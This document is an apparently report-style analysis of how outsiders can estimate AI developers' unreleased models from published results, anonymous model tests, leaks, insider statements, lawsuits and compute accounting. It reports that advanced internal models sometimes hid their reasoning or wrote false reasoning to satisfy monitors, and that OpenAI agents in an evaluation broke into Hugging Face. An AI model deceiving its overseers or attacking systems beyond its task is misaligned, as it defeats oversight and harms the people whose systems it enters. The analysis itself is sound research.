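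This answer is easy to check. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes rewriting the procedure from scratch to verify it. Starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and taking 20 bytes at a time gives the seed of the most familiar curve, P-256, on the 1,842nd try. The probability of matching a given 160-bit number by chance is about 1 in 2¹²¹, because there are only about 2³⁹ candidates to try. That estimate comes from the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and the longest search Valsorda lists, which runs to 7,026 tries. It is still unexplained why the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

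It is less clear how much people contributed. Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees with solving the riddle, so the half hour may not include all the work.

The result also does not show that Anthropic's internal models are ahead of public ones. A computer can run this search quickly. The hard part was thinking of the right generator and the clock, which a public model might also have done. Outsiders can still test this by asking public models trained before October 2026 the same question many times, with web access switched off. If those models regularly find the answer, the episode provides no evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models.

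Anthropic's earlier work on cryptography shows that a newly published result can come from a model that is months old. On 28 July 2026, the company published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened form of the encryption standard AES. The cryptography blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) noted that both came from a model that was still unreleased. This was Mythos Preview, which selected partners had been using since April. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost about $100,000 in computing at customer prices, and the researchers mostly managed the project, gave simple prompts and verified the results. When the attacks were published, Anthropic's staff had had the model for 154 days, and the company had built newer ones, including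 Model 2. An analyst who treated the attacks as the limit of Anthropic's ability in July would have been judging it by a model from February.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both the proof and a 76,000-line version with separate computer checks.

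Levent Alpöge, a professional mathematician, took part throughout. He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is therefore firm evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together, but weaker evidence of what Claude could do for someone with less mathematical skill.

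The proof is also hard to use as a measure of the internal lead, because "Claude" is the name of a family of models. Anthropic's customers had Fable 5.2 by 17 November. If Alpöge used that model, the proof shows how strong Anthropic's public products were, but if the model was unreleased, the proof shows the minimum capability of a model that outsiders cannot examine.

OpenAI's results raise the same difficulty. On 26 October it released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work used in the proof. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the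 public about three weeks later. If that model or a stronger one wrote the proof, OpenAI was already using it internally by 26 October.

On 24 November, when Astra was already on sale, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One of the solutions, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, has been verified in Lean. The later date makes it more plausible that a public model produced the solutions, but it does not show which one.

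The Olympiad score is more useful than the Riemann proof for estimating a lead, although the mathematics is far easier. OpenAI said its Olympiad model was unreleased, and outsiders could give the same six problems to public models within days. A famous conjecture is a poor repeated test because a model can look up the proof after publication. Contests with new problems every year avoid this.

### Ox Alpha and other unnamed models

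Companies sometimes let anyone use a new model without saying who made it, often through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many models. A model called Ox Alpha appeared there on 20 August 2026. The listing, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, gave no developer or price. It said that the model could take in just over a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and that the anonymous provider would keep users' requests.

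The public could use Ox Alpha from the first day, so it was not strictly an internal model, and outsiders could measure almost everything they can measure in a named product. One tester, whose results are on Hugging Face's *ox alpha* page, gave it one attempt at each task in Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Ox Alpha fully solved 18 of the 72 tasks that could be scored and used about 12 million tokens per attempt.

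The model became famous for its score on a sample of ten software tasks. TIC's en la Web's *Ox Alpha te regala un modelo de IA de primera fila* (2026) reports that it solved about 63% of the full set of 113, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. A model with a true success rate of 63% has about a 7% chance of solving at least nine out of ten. The standard error is 15 percentage points with ten tasks and under 5 with 113.

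Identifying the developer was harder. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 August that the leading theory pointed to the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, while a rival analysis suggested Microsoft. Both sides relied partly on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers use different token vocabularies, and a service reports how many tokens each request contains. Testers can therefore send unusual text to an anonymous model and compare the counts with those of known models. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, one such comparison pointed to a vocabulary published by OpenAI, which moved suspicion towards Microsoft's next model.

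The research firm CTGT got a different answer on 24 August. It sent Ox Alpha eleven text samples, including Thai, Arabic, Korean and emoji, and all eleven token counts matched those of Zhipu's GLM-5 series. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes CTGT's other clues: Ox Alpha returned the same distinctive error message as models hosted by Zhipu, users could not turn off its reasoning, and its randomness setting stopped at exactly 1.0, as Zhipu's does. These traits are more convincing together than separately, because a company can adopt another's tokenizer or imitate its settings. Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own.

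For four days, competent testers disagreed about whether Ox Alpha, a model of near-frontier ability, was Chinese or American. A government comparing the two countries would have had to leave it out or risk crediting it to the wrong one. In March, many observers attributed an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek, but *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* reports that it belonged to Xiaomi. They still had the right country, since both companies are Chinese.

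Some observers also mistook Ox Alpha, a low-cost Zhipu model, for an unreleased upgrade to the company's GLM-5.3. They guessed this because it could handle images and video and scored 87.5% on a test called Kingbench, just below GLM-5.3's 91.25%. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu priced at a twentieth of GLM-5.3 during a limited discount, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*.

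TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion at a time, and that Zhipu published the weights. Zhipu said that Chinese chips had handled all the requests but did not say which chips. The six-day test also does not show how long Zhipu's staff had been using the model beforehand, or what else they were using.

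Anonymous tests have given outsiders only a few days' warning. Zhipu anonymously tested an early version of GLM-5, which appeared as Pony Alpha on 6 February, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The company claimed the model five days later. An agency that tests anonymous models as they appear gets this warning, but learns little about models that a company keeps on its own servers.

### What a checked result leaves open

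A checked result is a lower bound on what a developer can do, and the bound is most secure for the company as a whole. Anthropic's people and computers together were able to find the seeds of the elliptic curves, whether a person or a model found them. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it cannot show whether a model wrote it, how long the work took or how many hints a mathematician gave. A foreign government depends on the company's account for those facts, and a company seeking customers or investors has a motive to exaggerate its model's share of the work.

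A single success also says little about reliability. If a model solves a given kind of open problem with probability *p*, and its developer tries *N* such problems independently, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts (*p* = 1%) has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (*N* = 300), which would give its developer something to announce. An outsider who sees the announcement but doesn't know *N* cannot distinguish this model from one that usually succeeds.

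The success rate is easier to estimate from a list of problems that the developer did not choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. This is much stronger evidence of broad mathematical ability than any one proof. It does not show whether AI systems failed on the other 68 problems or were never seriously tried on them, and it combines the work of several developers.

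A model may be too slow or expensive to do routinely what it has done once. Google's gold-level system took hours on a problem, and the faster version that subscribers received in August 2025 reached only bronze level. Anthropic's attacks on cryptographic algorithms cost $100,000 each, which a company or a state could afford but few users would pay for an ordinary task. If computing becomes cheaper, the same model could repeat such work far more often, so the present threat can be greater than an old result suggests, even if the developer has trained nothing new.

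The breadth of a model's abilities is no easier to infer. Mathematics and code-breaking are overrepresented among published results partly because outsiders can check them. A model that proves theorems may be mediocre at running a laboratory or planning a military operation, and skill at those tasks may never produce a result that outsiders can quickly verify.

A company's silence is the weakest evidence of what its models can do. The company may have published nothing because its model failed, because nobody tried, or because the result is dangerous or commercially valuable. Mythos Preview could probably have attacked HAWK in April, but no attack was published until late July. Companies have even more reason to hide a new method for training AI, since competitors could copy it. Published results therefore probably reveal least about models' ability to do AI research, which is the ability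 most likely to widen a developer's lead.

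## Leaks, incidents and statements by insiders

An AI company decides which results to publish, but it has less control over what its employees tell reporters, what they expose by accident and what thieves take. This evidence can cover things the company would rather not discuss. Its value depends on what the source had seen, why they spoke, who stayed silent, and whether it can be checked against a later release or document.

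### What employees told Axios in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills adds that the internal models have not yet reached the point of surpassing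 people in virtually every field.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson denied that much stronger models exist, but this is weak evidence that they do, because companies rarely discuss unreleased products. Anthropic also said that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, which is more informative because it confirms that the company had been working on a new base model.

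An analyst cannot convert "far more powerful" into a number of months, and it isn't certain which public models the sources had in mind. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only about a week earlier, calling it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Two dozen interviews take time, so some sources may have been comparing the internal models with older products.

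People familiar with a debate about a model have not necessarily used it, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Their motives could have led them to exaggerate. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which gave them a reason to stress the danger, and describing a model as extraordinarily powerful also makes the speaker's employer look good. Worried employees are probably more likely to call a reporter than contented ones, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff.

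Anthropic's own account in August was much milder. According to Axios, the company put Model 2 about a month ahead of its released models on general ability and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Both accounts may be accurate, since the August report covered models only up to 15 July. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests also fits what the employees described.

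The best support comes from the Riemann proof. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, so the proof shows the minimum capability of a model that Anthropic's customers did not have. It is therefore reasonable to believe Anthropic's internal models were clearly ahead of its public ones in November. The accounts don't support any particular number of months for Anthropic's lead, but they make four months a less secure upper limit than it was in the summer.

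### Several reports from one origin

Other outlets repeated the Axios article within a day. Raw Story retold it for American readers in *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), and Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, covered it in *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*. Less than 15 hours after the original, 凤凰网 published a Chinese version, *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026), whose title describes Anthropic's unreleased model as frighteningly strong.

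The Chinese version changed the Axios story. It describes the sources as familiar with internal tests, where Axios had said internal debates, which makes them sound like eyewitnesses. It also says they collectively declared the models completely beyond human control. It calls Anthropic's alignment lead the company's head of strategy, and it adds a blogger's claim that Anthropic has two new internal models and that the coming jump in ability will far exceed the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An official in Beijing who read only this version would think that more than 20 testers had confirmed a loss of control that Axios never reported.

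Simple arithmetic shows how much it matters to count origins instead of articles. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a model at least six months ahead of its public one, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report saying so is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With *k* independent reports,

odds after the reports = odds before × 3^*k*

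One report raises the probability to 43%, and four independent reports would raise it to 95%. But if three of the four only repeat the first, they all count as one report, and the probability should stay at 43%.

The same problem applies to the people Mills interviewed. If most of them had heard about the same few alarming tests, their agreement shows that the story was circulating inside the companies but adds little to the evidence from the tests themselves. The right value of *k* for the original article is more than one and probably well below 24.

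The origin of a rumour is often harder to trace on social media. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) follows a typical rumour from "leo", a leaker with a good record and about 34,000 followers, to an account with more than 130,000 followers that collects AI news, and then to investors and writers who add speculation. Some of these rumours are right. On 18 August users speculated that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts, and that it was probably Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two weeks later.

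A day earlier, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had theorised that a "Mythos 2" was finished and was helping to train a "Mythos 3". News accounts soon repeated this with siren emojis. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 three days before Patel's post, so his theory may have been partly based on the company's own report.

### Executives' claims and later releases

Executives know more about their company's models than almost anyone, and they speak under their own names, so outsiders can compare their claims with what the company later releases. But they also want to impress investors, customers and recruits, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

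A few days after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview that "we have models internally that perform at the level of Gemini 3" (Core Memory, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, 2025). Chen added that OpenAI would release them soon and could follow them with better ones.

Chen and the chief executive, Sam Altman, made similar claims to staff. According to The Information's *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains*, Chen told colleagues that a model codenamed Garlic was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in coding and reasoning. Altman told staff that another new model was "ahead" of Gemini 3. Both relied on OpenAI's internal evaluations, so the public claim and the two leaked ones come from the same source. The leaks do show that Chen's public and private claims were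 consistent, but a manager whose company has just fallen behind also has reason to reassure employees.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. It scored 73 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with Gemini 3 Pro and three points above OpenAI's previous public model, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. On a harder version of the index, The Decoder gives GPT-5.2 50 points and Gemini 3 Pro 48. If GPT-5.2 was one of the models Chen meant, Chen's claim was sound. It was also modest, since Chen said only that OpenAI had drawn level with a product anyone could buy. Outsiders learned this only weeks before they could test it themselves.

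Meta's model Avocado is a better test, because executives praised it and insiders criticised it before anyone outside the company could use it. In January 2026 Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called its new internal models "very good" but said that much post-training remained, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months*. In a leaked memo, a Meta product manager wrote that Avocado, which had just completed pretraining, already beat the best freely available base models and could compete with leading finished models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual tasks, according to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*.

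In March, three people told the New York Times that Avocado had beaten Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but could not match Gemini 3, and that Meta had delayed its release until at least May, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters the same about Avocado's performance. That person may have been one of the newspaper's three sources or may have seen the same test results, so the Reuters report may not be independent confirmation.

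Meta released the model on 8 April under the name Muse Spark. (CNBC, quoted by Currier (2026), identified it as Avocado in *Meta debuts new AI model, attempting to catch Google, OpenAI*.) It scored 52 on the harder version of the index, four points above Gemini 3 Pro, but by then other models had scored higher. The Next Web (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.

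The March leaks were wrong about the date and, on this index, about Gemini 3, but right that Meta trailed the leading companies. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) found that the model scored below the latest models from all three of those companies on a hard test of command-line work. Meta may have improved the model in the four weeks after the leaks, or its internal tests may have given more weight to programming. An analyst who had taken the leaks as the upper limit of Meta's ability would have been wrong within a month.

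The case also suggests that the two kinds of source err in opposite directions. News from executives and in memos tends to be good, while unnamed employees often talk to reporters when a project is in trouble. November's Axios article does not quite fit this pattern, because the bad news from its sources was that the models were too capable.

Even a well-placed executive knows much less about competitors. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its researcher Logan Graham predicted that other companies would release models of similar power in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Graham had first-hand knowledge of Mythos Preview but presumably not of unreleased models at OpenAI or Google, so his forecast was an informed guess.

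### Accidental exposure

Accidental leaks avoid some of the bias in deliberate statements because nobody chooses a leak's timing or content. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a default setting in its content management system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* reports that the documents described the model as the company's most powerful to date and "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic then confirmed that selected customers were testing the model and called it a "step change" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity.

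The documents were authentic, the company confirmed the main point, and it soon published detailed test results. Few leaks can be checked this well. However, some of the documents were drafts for publication, so the praise in them was promotional even though it came out early by accident.

In two rarer cases, exposures at Elon Musk's company xAI gave outsiders a way to use internal models directly. On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, put a script containing a private access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 language models used by xAI and still worked after a security consultant had warned Elez.

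The newest of the 52 models on the list was grok-4-0709, created on 9 July, which Tom's Guide called the latest version of Grok. The list therefore gives no sign of an unreleased successor, though the key may not have given access to all of xAI's models. Some later articles still gave the impression that xAI had many unreleased models. *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk*, from Tom's Guide, called the 52 models "private", and CPO Magazine described them as still in development.

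In an earlier leak, reported by KrebsOnSecurity in May 2025, an xAI employee exposed a key to at least 60 specialised or private models. They included one apparently made to reject unsuitable tweets and one for working with SpaceX data. The key also gave access to public models such as grok-2-1212, and to an apparently unreleased one called grok-2.5V. xAI had launched Grok 3 in February, so grok-2.5V was probably an abandoned intermediate version and not a sign of a hidden lead. The two lists may overlap, so adding 52 and 60 could overcount the internal models.

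That first key worked for about two months after the security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March. A foreign agency with the key could have tested the models on its own questions and compared the results with those of public models. Journalists published only a list of names, which showed that the models existed but not what they could do. The leak could therefore have given an intelligence service a far better estimate of xAI's internal lead than it gave the public.

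### Incidents and court records

An accident involving an unreleased model can reveal an ability that its developer did not plan to demonstrate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had agents able to penetrate a real company's systems, which is stronger evidence of capability than a score on a simulated network. METR investigated the incident and found that about 700 agents had joined in, so the attack shows what a large group of them could do but is weaker evidence of what a single agent could do.

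OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate this success, and Hugging Face could check its own systems for evidence. But outsiders usually hear about an incident only if it affects someone outside the company, so an equally capable model that stayed within its test environment would have left no public trace.

A lawsuit over the incident may produce better evidence. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for internal test results, the dates on which staff began using the models, and messages about what the company knew before the attack. Records from before a dispute are more reliable than answers prepared for the press, and witnesses who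 lie under oath risk prosecution.

A foreign government would see only the court records that became public. The judge may seal trade secrets, or the parties may settle before the records come out. A lawsuit also takes months or years, so any records about the models of July 2026 will be old by the time they appear. An agency could still use them to check its past estimates, comparing what it believed about OpenAI that summer with what the company had, and correct its methods.

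### What espionage could add

Governments can also learn about another state's unreleased models by stealing them. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, that Chinese spies mainly target unreleased models rather than famous products such as ChatGPT. In their view, internal models are the real frontier of American AI and are likely to be especially good at programming, scientific research and working autonomously. China could use a stolen model in military and cyber operations or to speed up its own AI research. It could also distil the model into smaller, cheaper ones, and so benefit from American computing power despite US limits on chip exports.

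The researchers wrote this before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. As evidence that theft is feasible, they cite a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details of its AI systems, and the 2024 prosecution of a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. They also say that some experts think no company can currently defend internet-connected systems against a determined state. These cases show that secrets can leave AI companies, but neither is known to have involved the theft of an unreleased frontier model.

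A rival has the most reason to steal an unreleased model when that model is far ahead of the public ones. If it is only a month ahead, the rival could wait for the next release and train on its outputs. But if the employees who spoke to Axios are right, waiting would leave the rival much further behind. Even when the lead is small, a rival might want the weights because it could then remove refusals and use abilities that the public version blocks.

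Stolen documents may be enough for a government that mainly wants to know how far ahead a rival is. Planning papers and staff messages could show when a company began using a model internally and name models it never intends to release. Test scores would also indicate a model's ability, if the thief learned the test conditions. Even genuine documents can mislead, as the memo about Avocado did by giving a more favorable picture than later tests. A company that suspected a breach could also plant false documents.

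With a stolen copy of the model, a government could run its own tests, as it can with an open-weight model. It would still need suitable hardware and a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic's description of Mythos as very expensive to serve suggests that the tests could be expensive too. The resulting estimate would also become outdated as the developer built better models.

The researchers warn that Chinese hackers could come to know more about American internal models than American leaders do. Because successful spies don't publish their findings, a foreign government's estimate may be much better than the public record would allow, and people outside that government have little way to tell.

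## Chips, electricity and spending as evidence

Every model, released or not, runs on chips that someone bought, in buildings that use electricity and give off heat. A foreign government can therefore estimate a developer's computing capacity without seeing its models. It can then subtract the known uses and consider whether the remainder would reveal that an unreleased model is running.

### Estimating capacity from outside

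Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to derive these figures for five American developers.

Chip sales are one starting point for estimating a laboratory's computing power. Buyers need time to install chips, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running. The analyst must then work out how many of those served Google DeepMind and how many served cloud customers, search or advertising. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%, so its estimate for the laboratory ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

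Satellite images show buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling capacity limits how many chips it can run. Suppose an analyst counts enough cooling units to remove 100 megawatts of heat. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so the site could run up to 69,000 of them. If the site contained Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the same power would support as much computing as about 121,000 H100s. An infrared image can show whether the cooling units are warm, and so roughly how much power the site is using at that moment, but not which chips are inside.

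Images also do not show who is using the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and press reports widely identify Anthropic as the user. Amazon has another large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence that Anthropic is the only user there is weaker.

Power figures are more direct evidence where a company publishes them. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that this corresponded to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It assumed that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and allowed a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads.

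An analyst can check the estimate from power against company accounts by dividing the yearly rate of spending on rented computing by the hourly price of a chip and by the 8,760 hours in a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, $3.58 billion a year at $1.95 an hour gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the result is 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for OpenAI at the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 and 384,000.

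Electricity and spending figures also conflict on how much computing capacity Anthropic had in 2025. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in OpenAI's estimate could explain the difference.

### What inspectors would add

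*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres, check which chips they contain, count them and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin these inspections immediately if they agreed to give access. Alternatively, they could locate new chips remotely by measuring how quickly the chips exchange signals with servers around the world, though anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

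Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting as a way to find out what the chips are doing. The operator keeps a register of every job, and a verifier re-runs some of them on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would add power meters and other sensors to estimate the site's total computing, which should match the declared jobs. They would also tap the connections between chips and compare the traffic with the register. Most of this equipment still needs to be developed and tested against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings alone would rarely identify a job that the operator wanted to disguise, though temporary access to the code would help.

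A register covers only the sites that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and Scher and Thiergart think it more reliable to track chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres. One reason is distributed training, in which many sites work on the same model. If a state spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites, they would draw about 145 megawatts in total, but each site would draw only about 7, no more than many ordinary data centres. Few factories make such chips, so counting them there could reveal that 100,000 were missing, if the count began before the state hid them.

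Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of each small group of chips. This would obstruct a large training run, but the chips could still run a finished model, including an unreleased one.

### Subtracting the known uses

An outsider with an estimate of a developer's capacity can do a rougher version of compute accounting:

remainder = total capacity − capacity serving customers − known training runs

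A hypothetical developer had 1 million H100-equivalents. Over three months of observation, customers' requests occupied an average of 500,000 of them. A known training run used 100,000 for half that time, which averages 50,000 over the whole period. The remaining 450,000 might have been running experiments, serving the company's own staff, training an undeclared model or standing idle.

| Term | Estimate | Possible error | Remainder if only this term is wrong |
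|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1,000,000 | ±250,000 | 200,000 to 700,000 |
| Serving customers | 500,000 | ±100,000 | 350,000 to 550,000 |
| Known training runs | 50,000 | ±25,000 | 425,000 to 475,000 |

A 25% error in the total is realistic, since Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is slightly wider than that. Subtracting the other terms makes the estimate smaller without reducing the error, so the same error is 56% of the remainder. If the errors in all three terms push the remainder in the same direction, it could be as low as 75,000 or as high as 825,000. If the errors are independent, a more typical range is 180,000 to 720,000.

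The analyst can make a better estimate if the company discloses what share of its computing serves customers, even if the total stays secret. Overestimating the total then also means overestimating customers' use, and the two errors partly cancel. With a share of 50%, give or take ten percentage points, the worst-case range narrows to between 225,000 and 725,000.

### How leading developers divide their computing

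The most recent breakdown of a leading developer's computing spending comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. That leaves about $6 billion or more for other uses, before the analyst subtracts any training runs.

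Known training runs account for little of this. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished model, make up a small fraction of spending on research computing. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, the median estimate of that fraction was about 12% excluding its Hailuo models, which Epoch AI considered similar to OpenAI's. If 12% also held for Anthropic, final runs would have cost about $0.7 billion, and nearly 60% of total computing spending would still be left. Most of that probably went to experiments, which every developer runs in large numbers whether or not it has a strong unreleased model.

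The division also changes from year to year. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving its models in 2024 and $4 billion on training and research. In 2025 the two were roughly equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 40% of its 2025 computing budget on customers, so the share seems to have fallen in 2026. The amounts go out of date even faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the entire first half.

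### Whether internal deployment would be visible

OpenAI has published enough about its researchers' use of AI to test whether internal deployment would stand out. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, covers their use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

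Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has 2,000 researchers. If their average use equaled the median, their agents would use $4.8 million of computing a day. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day, so the agents would account for 3.5% of that spending.

The average is probably well above the median, because a few people use far more than the rest. According to an OpenAI report from September, the median in mid-August was just over $600 a day, but the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 by November. If nobody used more than that, the average could be at most $12,700, with half the researchers using $2,400 and the other half $23,000.

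| Average per researcher per day | Total for 2,000 researchers | Share of daily computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $4.8 million | 3.5% |
| $12,700 | $25.4 million | 19% |

Customer prices include a profit margin, so using them overstates both shares. If running the models costs OpenAI half of what it charges, the shares fall to about 2% and 9%. However, the shares cover only researchers, which makes them too low. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly all of OpenAI's staff used its coding agent. The dollar figures also seem to cover only the text that agents process, leaving out the chips used by the experiments they start.

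An outsider would probably miss internal use on this scale. For the hypothetical developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5% is 35,000, much less than the uncertainty in the remainder. Internal use could grow tenfold and still fit within the range. Even an outsider who knew the total exactly would have to distinguish staff use from experiments, and companies may record both as research spending.

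This could change if use keeps growing at its recent pace. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that rate on usage valued at customer prices, and the median, which rose from $600 in August to $2,400 in October, is consistent with it. Three more doublings would raise the lower estimate from $4.8 million to $38 million a day, or 28% of the average daily bill for 2026. OpenAI would then have to buy more chips or take them from customers and training. Its accounts might show a falling share for customers, though a burst of experiments would also lower that share.

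### The limit on scale and the choice of model

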